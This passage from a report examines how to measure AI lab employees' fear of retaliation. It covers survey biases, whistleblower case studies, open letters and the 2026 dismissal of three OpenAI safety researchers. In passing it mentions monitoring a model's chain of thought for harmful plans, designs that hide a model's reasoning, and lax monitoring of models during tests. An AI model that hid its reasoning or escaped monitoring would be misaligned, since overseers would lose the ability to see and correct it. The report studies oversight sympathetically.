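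Answers to the two questions also vary differently with age. The share uncomfortable voicing concerns was 10% overall but 15% among people aged 45 to 64. The share who said fear would keep them from reporting was highest among the youngest, at 41% of those aged 18 to 34, and fell to 21% at ages 55 to 64 and 8% at 65 and over.

Lab staff are probably younger than American workers as a whole, and that alone could raise the share who say fear would stop them. Nationally, 41% of workers aged 18 to 34 and 35% of those aged 35 to 44 said it would. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of a lab's employees are in the younger group and 30% are in the older one. If they answered like other Americans their age, the lab's figure would be 0.7 × 41% + 0.3 × 35%, or about 39%. That is six points above the national figure, entirely because of age.

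Outten & Golden represents whistleblowers, and its report is about whether American workplaces face an ethical crisis. The firm features the 33% prominently, but it also published results that don't fit that theme. For example, 95% of respondents trusted their employer to take misconduct complaints seriously. The question was how much they trusted their employer, so the 95% may include people with only a little trust.

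EY's 54% is a share of employees who had used a hotline, so it leaves out those who gave in to pressure not to use one. It probably understates how often people who consider using a hotline are pressured. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that EY gave no further details, so "pressure" could mean anything from an executive's threat to a colleague's advice to let it go.

Nearly 65% of board members and 57% of senior managers in EY's survey felt pressure not to report misconduct, according to Ethisphere, a company that promotes business ethics. One possible reason is that they have more to report. In Doteveryone's survey, 47% of executives and senior managers had experienced a potentially harmful decision, more than twice the share among junior staff. A lab survey that reached only engineers could miss some of the people under the most pressure.

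Leaders are also poor judges of how safe their staff feel. In EY's survey, 33% of board members thought that whistleblowers at their organisation now had more protection, compared with 14% of employees. HRreview reports a similar contrast from Writer's survey, in which 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. That gap is harder to interpret, because if 70% of the staff at every company felt safe, an executive who said that employees were comfortable would be right about most of them.

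Employers have meanwhile been adding hotlines. EY found that the number of organisations without one had halved since 2022. Personnel Today's *Hotlines fail to quell concerns over whistleblowing at global businesses* reported this as a doubling of the number with one, which is a far bigger change. For example, if the share without a hotline had fallen from 20% in 2022 to 10% two years later, the share with one would have risen only from 80% to 90%.

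Writer's 30% is the baseline most likely to appear in articles about AI and whistleblowing, because it concerns "harmful or unethical AI behaviour". HRreview attributes the figure to Writer and says the 2,400 respondents were spread across the UK, but Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists five countries (the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Australia). It also lists six departments, including finance, marketing and sales, none of which is engineering or research.

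Writer's summary post doesn't mention the 30% figure, which presumably comes from the full report, so the question is available here only in HRreview's paraphrase. Writer also wanted publicity. *Case Study*, published by Workplace Intelligence, the research firm Writer hired, quotes a Writer vice-president who was pleased that the two companies' last survey together had earned over 100 media mentions in four weeks.

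These office workers also had reason to fear being seen as unwilling to use AI, a suspicion that lab engineers are unlikely to face. According to Writer, 60% of companies planned to lay off employees who wouldn't adopt AI, so a paralegal who reports that a chatbot has invented a court case might worry that her manager will think she is one of them.

### Feared and actual retaliation

Most of these surveys measure what employees fear or expect, but someone deciding whether to speak up also needs to know how often people who do so suffer for it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

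Beri and Baker found that 17 to 20 of the 30 whistleblowers (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation, a range they give because the evidence was sometimes unclear. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half, though it helped the careers of at least 17%. Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified.

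At least 13 of the 30, and possibly as many as 25, had feared retaliation before they reported. This roughly matches what happened to them, but because all 30 spoke up, it doesn't show how well-founded the fears of silent colleagues were.

The MSPB's 1980 survey of US federal staff found a much lower rate of reprisals and threats, one in five. The two results are compatible because retaliation helps make a case famous. Journalists have little reason to cover a case in which a manager thanks an engineer and fixes the problem.

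Suppose that 1,000 people report a concern and 200 of them face retaliation, which is the MSPB's one in five (the other numbers here are invented). If 6% of those 200 cases become well known, that adds 12 cases to the public lists. If only 1% of the other 800 do, that adds 8. Retaliation then appears in 60% of the 20 listed cases, although the true risk was 20%. Even a random sample from the lists would show about 60%.

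The well-known whistleblowers also took bigger risks than an ordinary employee who raises a concern. Half of them went outside the organisation with their first report, and at least 83% did so with their last. The great majority used their own names, which let their employers identify and punish them, though Beri and Baker attribute the high share partly to their choice of famous cases. The wrongdoing they reported was often grave, most commonly fraud or safety violations, and far more serious than a lab researcher's complaint to her manager that a test was badly designed.

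Other errors could instead make retaliation look less common than it is. The lists leave out people whose reports achieved nothing, including anyone dismissed before the story got out. News articles are also more likely to mention a dismissal than a poor performance review or a missed promotion, the punishments AIWI's insiders said they expected. Overall, the 57–67% is probably too high for someone who raises a concern internally, but the true rate of subtler retaliation could be higher than the case files suggest.

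The relevance of the famous cases depends on what a lab employee plans to do. An employee who takes confidential documents about a leading AI company to a newspaper may well become a famous case, so the 57–67% rate is a reasonable warning for her. For an employee who emails her manager, the MSPB's rate of one in five is closer, although it comes from federal employees more than 40 years ago, and no comparable rate exists for the labs.

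### Are lab staff more afraid than other workers?

Several published figures invite a comparison that doesn't hold up.

| Figure for lab or AI staff | Tempting baseline | Why they don't match |
|---|---|---|
| 82% of Movchan's AI workers had stayed quiet in a meeting because speaking felt risky | 33% of US employees say fear would prevent them from reporting issues | Movchan asked about the past and Outten & Golden about the future |
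| 55% of AIWI's respondents did not know of their company's whistleblowing policy or where to find it | 44% of US employees did not know of government whistleblower programmes | A company policy and a government programme are different things to know about |
| All of AIWI's respondents had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concern or act on it | 95% of US employees trusted their employer to take complaints seriously | One question concerns the government and the other the employer |

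Existing surveys can't show whether lab staff's answers are higher or lower than normal, because their questions don't match those put to other workers. Movchan's respondents may also include nobody from a frontier lab, and AIWI has not said how many people answered.

It's also unclear from general knowledge about the labs whether their staff should be more or less afraid to speak up than other workers. Skills that rivals want and large savings should make them bolder than most employees, if the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study are a guide. Unvested equity, visas and the small number of possible employers should make them more cautious. The 2019 Doteveryone survey is the only one here in which AI workers and other tech workers answered the same questions. Its results suggest that AI workers saw more to worry about and were more likely to leave over it, but don't show that they were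 more afraid.

Besides the federal item, a future lab survey could borrow Outten & Golden's question about whether fear would prevent reporting, if the firm will share its wording. The question is recent and was put to employees in general, whereas federal staff have legal protections that lab staff lack. The firm also gives the results by age, so a surveyor could compare lab staff aged 18 to 34 with the 41% of Americans that age who said yes.

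## How much a small self-selected sample can show

A lab survey that copied Outten & Golden's question word for word could still give a misleading figure if the employees who answered differed from those who did not. Suppose a surveyor posts an anonymous link for the staff of a hypothetical lab with 5,000 employees, and 40 people answer, of whom 28 (70%) say they fear retaliation. Assume that all 40 work at the lab, answered honestly and took part only once. They are still a self-selected sample because they chose to take part, rather than being picked at random from a staff list.

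### The usual margin of error

Pollsters usually attach a margin of error to a percentage to show how far a random sample's result could differ from the true figure by chance. The standard formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For the lab, where 70% of 40 respondents said they fear retaliation, it gives 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/40) = 0.142, or about 14 points either way. A pollster would then report that between 56% and 84% of staff fear retaliation.

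The formula would be right if the surveyor had picked 40 names at random and all 40 people had answered. About 95 of every 100 ranges calculated that way would include the true share. The size of the lab would hardly matter. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) explains this by comparing a random sample to a spoonful of soup, which is enough to taste a pot of any size as long as the cook has stirred it.

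Volunteers are not a random sample. Employees who fear retaliation may be more or less willing than their colleagues to fill in the form, and the 14-point margin of error does not account for any resulting nonresponse bias.

### The range with no assumptions

Without assumptions about the 4,960 people who did not answer, the survey gives almost no information about the share of all staff who fear retaliation. If none of them do, the share is 28 out of 5,000, or 0.6%. If all of them do, it is 4,988 out of 5,000, or 99.8%. The width of this range always equals the share of staff who did not answer, here 99.2%.

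Election polls have the same problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, recalculated the result of a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 took part. By the usual method, 54.4% of those who chose either Donald Trump or Joe Biden favoured Trump, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the voters who didn't take part, the result became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

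The extremes are implausible, so it helps to state an assumption and see how far it narrows the range. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that between 30% and 70% of the missing voters favoured Trump, the margin of error fell to 19.7 points. When they assumed that the missing voters favoured Biden by up to 10 points more than respondents did, the estimate was 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1. At the lab, a surveyor might assume that the share of fearful staff among people who did not answer is within 20 points of the share among those who did. The true figure would then lie between about 50% and 90%. A reader who disagrees with the 20-point limit can substitute another, which isn't possible when a report gives only "70%, plus or minus 14".

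### Who is more likely to answer

The estimated share of all staff who fear retaliation depends on how much more or less likely fearful staff were to answer. The respondents include 28 fearful people and 12 others, a ratio of 2.33 to 1. If fearful staff were three times as likely to answer, the ratio among all staff would be a third of that, 0.78 to 1, so 44% of staff would fear retaliation.

| Fearful staff's chance of answering, compared with other staff | True share who fear retaliation |
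|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 19% |
| Three times as high | 44% |
| Twice as high | 54% |
| The same | 70% |
| Half as high | 82% |
| A third as high | 88% |

All six rows fit the survey's results equally well. In the 44% case, about 2,190 staff are fearful and 1.3% of them answered, compared with 0.4% of the other 2,810. In the 88% case, 4,375 are fearful and 0.6% of them answered, compared with 1.9% of the other 625. A gap of about one percentage point between the two groups' response rates, in one direction or the other, is therefore enough for the same results to fit a true figure of either 44% or 88%.

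A voluntary survey about retaliation may over-represent employees who have experienced it. An engineer whose manager sidelined her after she objected to a launch has a reason to respond, and the survey may be the first time anyone has asked her about it. A contented colleague has little reason to spend five minutes on the form, just as contented staff had little reason to contact Gladstone AI.

On the other hand, someone who fears retaliation may see the survey itself as a risk. After the dismissals at OpenAI, a frightened employee could reasonably ignore a link from an outside safety group. Many of the AI ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues approached for interviews were similarly cautious and declined.

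Both pressures may act at once on different people. Moderately worried staff might be the most willing to answer, while the most frightened and the contented don't respond. The survey could then report roughly the right percentage of fearful staff and still misrepresent how severe their fear is.

Even a unanimous answer from a small sample can overstate how common a view is. All the respondents to AIWI's 2025 survey had little or no confidence in how the government would handle their concern, but there may have been only 11 of them. If 11 people picked at random all agreed, the true share could plausibly be as low as 76%, because a share of 76% would produce 11 matching answers about one time in 20. If people who distrust the government were also three times as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share could be as low as about 52%.

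### Meng's formula

Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out exactly how self-selection produces an error in a survey percentage:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the survey's figure minus the true one, and f is the share of the population who responded. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people differ on the question. For a yes-or-no question it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share, so it is zero if everyone agrees and has a maximum of 0.5, when opinion splits evenly. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across all 5,000 staff between answering the survey and fearing retaliation. It is positive if fearful staff were more likely than others to answer, negative if less likely, and zero if equally likely.

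The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, however the surveyor collected it. In the 44% case:

- The error is 70% minus 43.75%, or 0.2625.
- The response share f is 40/5,000, or 0.008, so √((1 − f)/f) is √124, or about 11.1.
- σ is √(0.4375 × 0.5625), or about 0.496.
- ρ is therefore 0.2625 ÷ (11.1 × 0.496), or about 0.048.

A correlation of about 0.05 is thus enough to turn 44% into 70%. A random sample of n people typically misses the true share by σ/√n, which equals the survey's error of 0.2625 when n is (0.496 ÷ 0.2625)², or 3.6. The surveyor would therefore have learned about as much by picking four names at random from the staff directory and getting an honest answer from each. The 88% case needs a negative correlation of the same size, and there too the 40 answers are about as informative as four random ones.

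A correlation of 0.05 is fairly large for a survey with so few respondents. Meng points out that when about 1% of a population responds, the correlation can't go much above 0.10. In the 44% case it would reach only 0.10 even if all 40 respondents were fearful, so 0.048 is nearly half the maximum. Chance alone in a random sample would typically produce a correlation of about 0.014 in either direction. The response rates in the previous example, 1.3% against 0.4%, are therefore a better guide than the correlation to whether such a bias is plausible.

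The survey's own data can't reveal ρ, because they include only people who answered. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, once they know how people voted, but a lab has no official count of frightened employees to compare with the survey.

### What happened when researchers could check

Researchers have tested surveys on subjects where the true figure is known. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per round, overestimated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses per round was off by about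 4 points.

In April, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Facebook and the Census Bureau had both invited people at random, so the bias came from whom they could reach and who chose to reply. An open link gives researchers even less control over who takes part.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's formula to a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The organisers chose respondents from a polling company's pool to resemble American adults in characteristics such as gender and race, but Trump's supporters were still under-represented, as they had been in 2016. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative as a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as a random sample of 17.

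The correlation behind these errors was only about −0.004, but in Texas, where some 11 million people voted, it shifted the result by about 11 points. At a lab of 5,000 with 40 respondents, the same correlation would shift the result by only about 2 points, because 40 people are a much larger share of the staff than 4,222 are of Texas voters. However, fear of retaliation probably affects whether someone answers a survey about retaliation far more than a preference for Trump affects whether someone answers a general political survey.

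Opt-in surveys, whose respondents choose to join, are less accurate on average than surveys that recruit at random. In 2021 Pew Research Center put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 adults each. On 28 questions with a known answer, the three opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the three randomly recruited panels by 2.6 (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a comparison based on 50 measures, also found that opt-in panels were the least accurate.

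In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), some of the largest errors in the opt-in samples were on work and benefits. These samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 percentage points and overstated the share receiving food stamps by 16. Much of the error seems to have come from people who clicked "yes" to nearly everything. About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels.

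An unpaid lab survey should attract fewer people like that. But Pew asked about everyday matters such as marriage and smoking, which probably had little effect on who signed up. The subject of a retaliation survey influences who takes part, so 5.8 points isn't a good estimate of the typical error in lab surveys.

Random recruitment doesn't fully solve the problem either. Pew's random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples were within a point. Pew attributes the error to politically and civically engaged people being over-represented on the random panels. Employees who answer a safety survey may likewise be more public-spirited than their colleagues and more willing to raise a concern.

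### What professional guidance asks of surveyors

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), which sets ethical standards for pollsters, classifies people recruited through social media or personal networks as a non-probability sample, meaning that each person's chance of selection is unknown (AAPOR 2022). That would include AIWI's 2025 survey.

AAPOR used to call a margin of sampling error for self-selected samples "misleading" (quoted in Langer, 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*), but it relaxed this position in 2015. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) allows researchers to give a measure of precision only if they define it and explain the model behind it, how they checked the model's assumptions and how they calculated the measure. Otherwise they must state that the sample is non-probability, that they are giving no measure of precision, and how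 this might affect the conclusions.

Explaining the model properly would be hard for a lab survey. AAPOR (2016) gives sample wording for several methods of calculating precision, and each example assumes that the estimates are approximately unbiased. For a lab survey, that would mean assuming that fearful and contented staff were equally likely to answer, which is in doubt. The guidance also allows researchers not to estimate precision, which is the more honest choice for a small survey of volunteers.

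Some survey organisations use the ordinary methods anyway. Langer quotes CHIP50, an American survey project, which calls confidence intervals for such samples "technically inappropriate" but says it follows common practice by using them.

The code also requires researchers to publish the exact questions, the sponsor, the dates, how they recruited people, whether they paid respondents, how they weighted the answers and how they stopped people answering twice. A surveyor at the invented lab could meet the rule on precision by writing: "Forty employees answered an open link, and 28 said they feared retaliation. We did not select them at random, so we give no margin of error. Fearful staff may have been more or less likely to answer, and we cannot tell which."

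### What a small sample can still show

A self-selected sample is better evidence for a minimum count than for a percentage. If the surveyor has confirmed that respondents work at the lab and they answered honestly, at least 28 employees fear retaliation, whatever the other 4,960 think. That is only 0.6% of all staff, but the minimum can be much more informative for a small group. If 20 of the 28 belong to a safety team of 50, at least 40% of that team fears retaliation, even if none of the other 30 members do. A surveyor who wants to make a firm claim about a lab might therefore learn more by concentrating on one team, though respondents are easier to identify in a smaller team.

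Repeated surveys can show change if the mix of respondents stays the same. One of the main aims of Delphi-Facebook, the Facebook vaccine survey, was to track trends, and *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that a survey with biased totals can still be suited to tracking them. But Bradley and colleagues found that Delphi-Facebook overstated both the level of vaccination and its rise.

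A self-selected survey can exaggerate a change even if people's willingness to respond stays the same. Suppose fearful staff are always three times as likely to answer as their colleagues. If the true share of fearful staff rises from 10% to 30%, the share in the survey will rise from 25% to 56%. The survey gets the direction right but shows an increase of 31 points instead of 20.

If willingness to answer changes between surveys, the results can show a trend in the wrong direction. Suppose fearful staff are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer the first survey, but after the lab dismisses several outspoken researchers the following year, they are only equally likely to answer the second. If the true share of fearful staff rises from 44% to 50%, the surveys will show a fall from 70% to 50%. Executives could then cite the results as proof that employees had become less afraid.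 The dismissals at OpenAI could distort a comparison between 2025 and 2027 in the same way.

Agreement between surveys is stronger evidence if they are biased in different directions. People who answer an advocacy group's survey may be more fearful than their colleagues, while employees answering their own company's survey may hide their fear. If the first survey found that 70% feared retaliation and the second found 60%, it would be hard to argue that most staff were unafraid. Agreement between surveys with similar biases is much weaker evidence. In May 2021, the Facebook and Census surveys' estimates of vaccination were within about 3 points of each other, but both were off by at least 14 points.

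### Which remedies help

The most effective remedy is to draw names at random from a list of staff. Suppose an outside evaluator invites 100 randomly chosen employees from the lab's directory, 60 answer, and 42 of those (70%) fear retaliation. With no assumption about the 40 who didn't answer, between 42% and 82% of the 100 fear retaliation. Allowing for chance in which 100 were invited, the range for the whole lab is about 32% to 90%, which is wide but far narrower than 0.6% to 99.8%.

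Random invitations also limit how much self-selection can distort the result. For the true share among the 100 to be 44%, about 96% of the fearful people invited would have to answer, but only 32% of the others. Among volunteers, response rates of 1.3% and 0.4% were enough. Bradley and colleagues point out that bias generally does the most damage at the first stage where people select themselves. With a good list, that stage involves the 100 people invited rather than all 5,000 employees.

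Reminders raise the response rate and provide a rough test for bias. Suppose that 30 of the 100 answer the first invitation and 24 of them (80%) fear retaliation, while another 30 answer after a reminder and 18 of them (60%) fear it. The drop suggests that people who are slower to answer are less afraid, so the 40 who never answer may be less afraid still. If 40% of them fear retaliation, the share for all 100 is 58%, compared with 70% among those who answered.

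Comparing early and late respondents could mislead if the people who never answer are the most frightened. To protect anonymity, the surveyor also has to send reminders to everyone and record only whether an answer came before or after the reminder. With an open link the comparison is weaker, because late respondents may just have found the survey through a different newsletter.

Weighting counts some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the staff on known characteristics. Suppose safety researchers are 10% of the invented lab's staff but 20 of its 40 volunteers. If 18 of those 20 fear retaliation, and 10 of the other 20 volunteers do, the weighted result is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54%. That is probably closer to the truth than the unweighted 70%, because the survey over-represented a worried group. But the surveyor would need to know the make-up of the staff, which labs rarely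 publish in detail.

The adjustment relies on respondents resembling the non-respondents in their own group. If fearful sales staff were more likely to take part than contented ones, 54% is still too high. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting can't reduce the bias when nothing is known about non-respondents. Household Pulse weighted its responses by race and education but still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points in late May 2021. Weighting removed most of the error in Chooi's election survey, but only because the organisers used the actual election result to calculate the weights. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, calls each person's chance of joining such a sample "unknown (and unknowable)". Langer lists eight studies in which adjustments did not consistently improve the accuracy of opt-in surveys.

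Weighting also makes the result less stable. In the example, each of the 20 other staff counts nine times as much as a safety researcher, so the 40 answers are about as precise as 24 equally weighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that this standard calculation of effective sample size leaves out any selection bias that remains after weighting. An effective sample size of 24 could therefore still be far too optimistic.

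Recruiting more volunteers in the same way does almost nothing to reduce the bias. Suppose the surveyor promotes the link until 400 people have answered, and fearful staff are still three times as likely to take part. About 280 of the 400 will say they fear retaliation, so the survey will still show 70%, while the true share will still be 44%. The 400 answers will be about as accurate an estimate of that share as the 40 were, or as a random sample of four. The conventional margin of error, however, will shrink from 14 points to 4.5, so the wrong figure will look more reliable. Meng summarizes the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The extra volunteers would raise the minimum count of fearful staff from 28 to 280, which is useful, but a surveyor with a limited budget would learn more about the lab as a whole by persuading 60 of 100 randomly chosen employees to answer.

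## Checking the answers against what employees and companies do

A surveyor can compare employees' own accounts of what they fear with what has happened in public: the letters staff sign, the resignations they announce, the people companies dismiss and the policies companies publish. This evidence doesn't come from a random sample either. But someone who signs a letter by name could lose their job, a risk people don't take when they exaggerate on an anonymous form.

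### Open letters

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed "A Right to Warn", an open letter about how AI companies treat staff who raise concerns. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking concerns to anyone except the companies responsible. According to Engadget, they wanted four commitments: no retaliation, an anonymous way to raise concerns with the public and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that prevent staff from speaking out.

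Two years later a far larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July, according to Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A copy of the list that GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total later reached 1,386.

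Early in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". Engadget reports that about half of them gave their names. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter in which Amazon staff criticised their employer's AI plans.

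| Date | Letter | Whom the signatories criticised or petitioned | Signatures | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A Right to Warn | AI companies, including their own employers | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Late 2025 | Amazon staff letter | Their own employer | Over 1,000 | No count found |
| Early 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff, in support of Anthropic | The US government | Over 450 | About 50% |
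| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | The US government | 1,134 at launch | 267 (24%) |

The share of signatories who withheld their names roughly halved between the 2024 letter and Pacing the Frontier, but this doesn't show that fear halved. The 2024 letter had only 13 signatories, so each person's choice changed its share by about eight percentage points. The 2024 signatories also criticised the companies directly, and some had already left them.

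The anonymous share of signatures can even fall because fear has risen. In an invented example, 100 employees agree with a letter. Twenty sign by name, 20 sign anonymously and 60 are too frightened to sign, so half of the signatures are anonymous. The company then dismisses a critic. The same 20 employees sign a second letter by name, but 15 of the 20 anonymous signatories no longer dare to sign. The anonymous share falls to 5 of 25 signatures, or 20%.

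Signing anonymously also takes some trust. Engadget reports that all the signatories of the letter backing Anthropic were verified as current employees, so somebody outside the companies had presumably seen proof of the anonymous signatories' identities. Anyone unwilling to take that risk is missing from both the named and the anonymous counts. Other people withhold their names for reasons unrelated to their employer, such as avoiding online abuse or calls from reporters. Organisers could add an optional question asking signatories why they prefer to be anonymous.

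Pacing the Frontier is a weak test of fear because employers supported it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed. OpenAI said in a statement, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to the necessary tools. An engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her own management. Still, 267 people withheld their names, which is more surprising. They may have doubted that the endorsement would last, worked for a company that was less supportive than OpenAI, or valued their privacy.

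Signing a letter that pleases the boss can reveal little about an employee's willingness to raise concerns, as an earlier case at OpenAI shows. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that several safety-minded employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed. With so many colleagues signing, it probably took more nerve not to.

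The letters show that at least 867 people were willing to ask publicly for the means to slow down the technology they build. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the eventual 1,386 signatories were about 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. That implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, above the 10,000 assumed earlier. The other 90% or so include people who disagreed, never saw the letter or were afraid, in unknown proportions.

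### Resignations and organising in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted current employees to speak under their own names. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted similar warnings in a personal capacity. The Irish Times reports that Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind followed.

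Other staff organised, and some urged executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

Employees may be less afraid than the surveys imply. Hubinger said publicly that his employer's product might kill everyone, and Anthropic did not visibly punish him. Lab researchers are hard to replace, and Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies worry about staff coming to see them as "the bad guys", which would make hiring and retention harder. On this view, anonymous surveys mostly attract the frightened minority, while their colleagues post freely.

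The opposite reading is that only people with the least to lose speak up. Coxon had already resigned and Mishkin had left. Hubinger and Marks lead teams, and either could presumably find another job quickly. A junior engineer on a work visa has none of these protections, and news coverage wouldn't show that she had stayed silent.

Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, they may speak publicly more often because they are more worried, whether or not they are safer. A researcher could test this by asking junior and senior staff how worried they are and whether they have spoken publicly, then comparing people with the same level of worry. If equally worried juniors speak much less, fear or insecurity is a more likely explanation.

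It also matters what employees are afraid of. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told reporters that people had stayed quiet because they were scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. That fear can vanish in a week once respected colleagues say the same thing, while fear of dismissal remains. The reporting fits this distinction, since Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch gave their opinions about AI under their own names, but the dozen employees who described what was happening inside the companies did so anonymously.

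Two OpenAI employees had also warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter from members of Congress, which cites The New York Times. If the account is accurate, the two employees spoke up despite any fear they had, but their warning changed nothing.

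### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. On 1 October the company dismissed him along with Wang and Mikita Balesni.

All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

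The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

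On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. About a week later, managers dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

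The three describe different explanations:

- Korbak says someone told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. METR had also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help examine the logs from the attack.
- Balesni says OpenAI objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations. He and Korbak both say that leaders also cited the disappearing messages.
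- Wang says the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to her, she had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved tool, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

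On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that the handling of their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI had to guess where the line was. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

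OpenAI replied the next day. Its statement, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which it did not describe, and said it kept employment matters private. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns and added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." It agreed with the researchers that the industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Later, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, it referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

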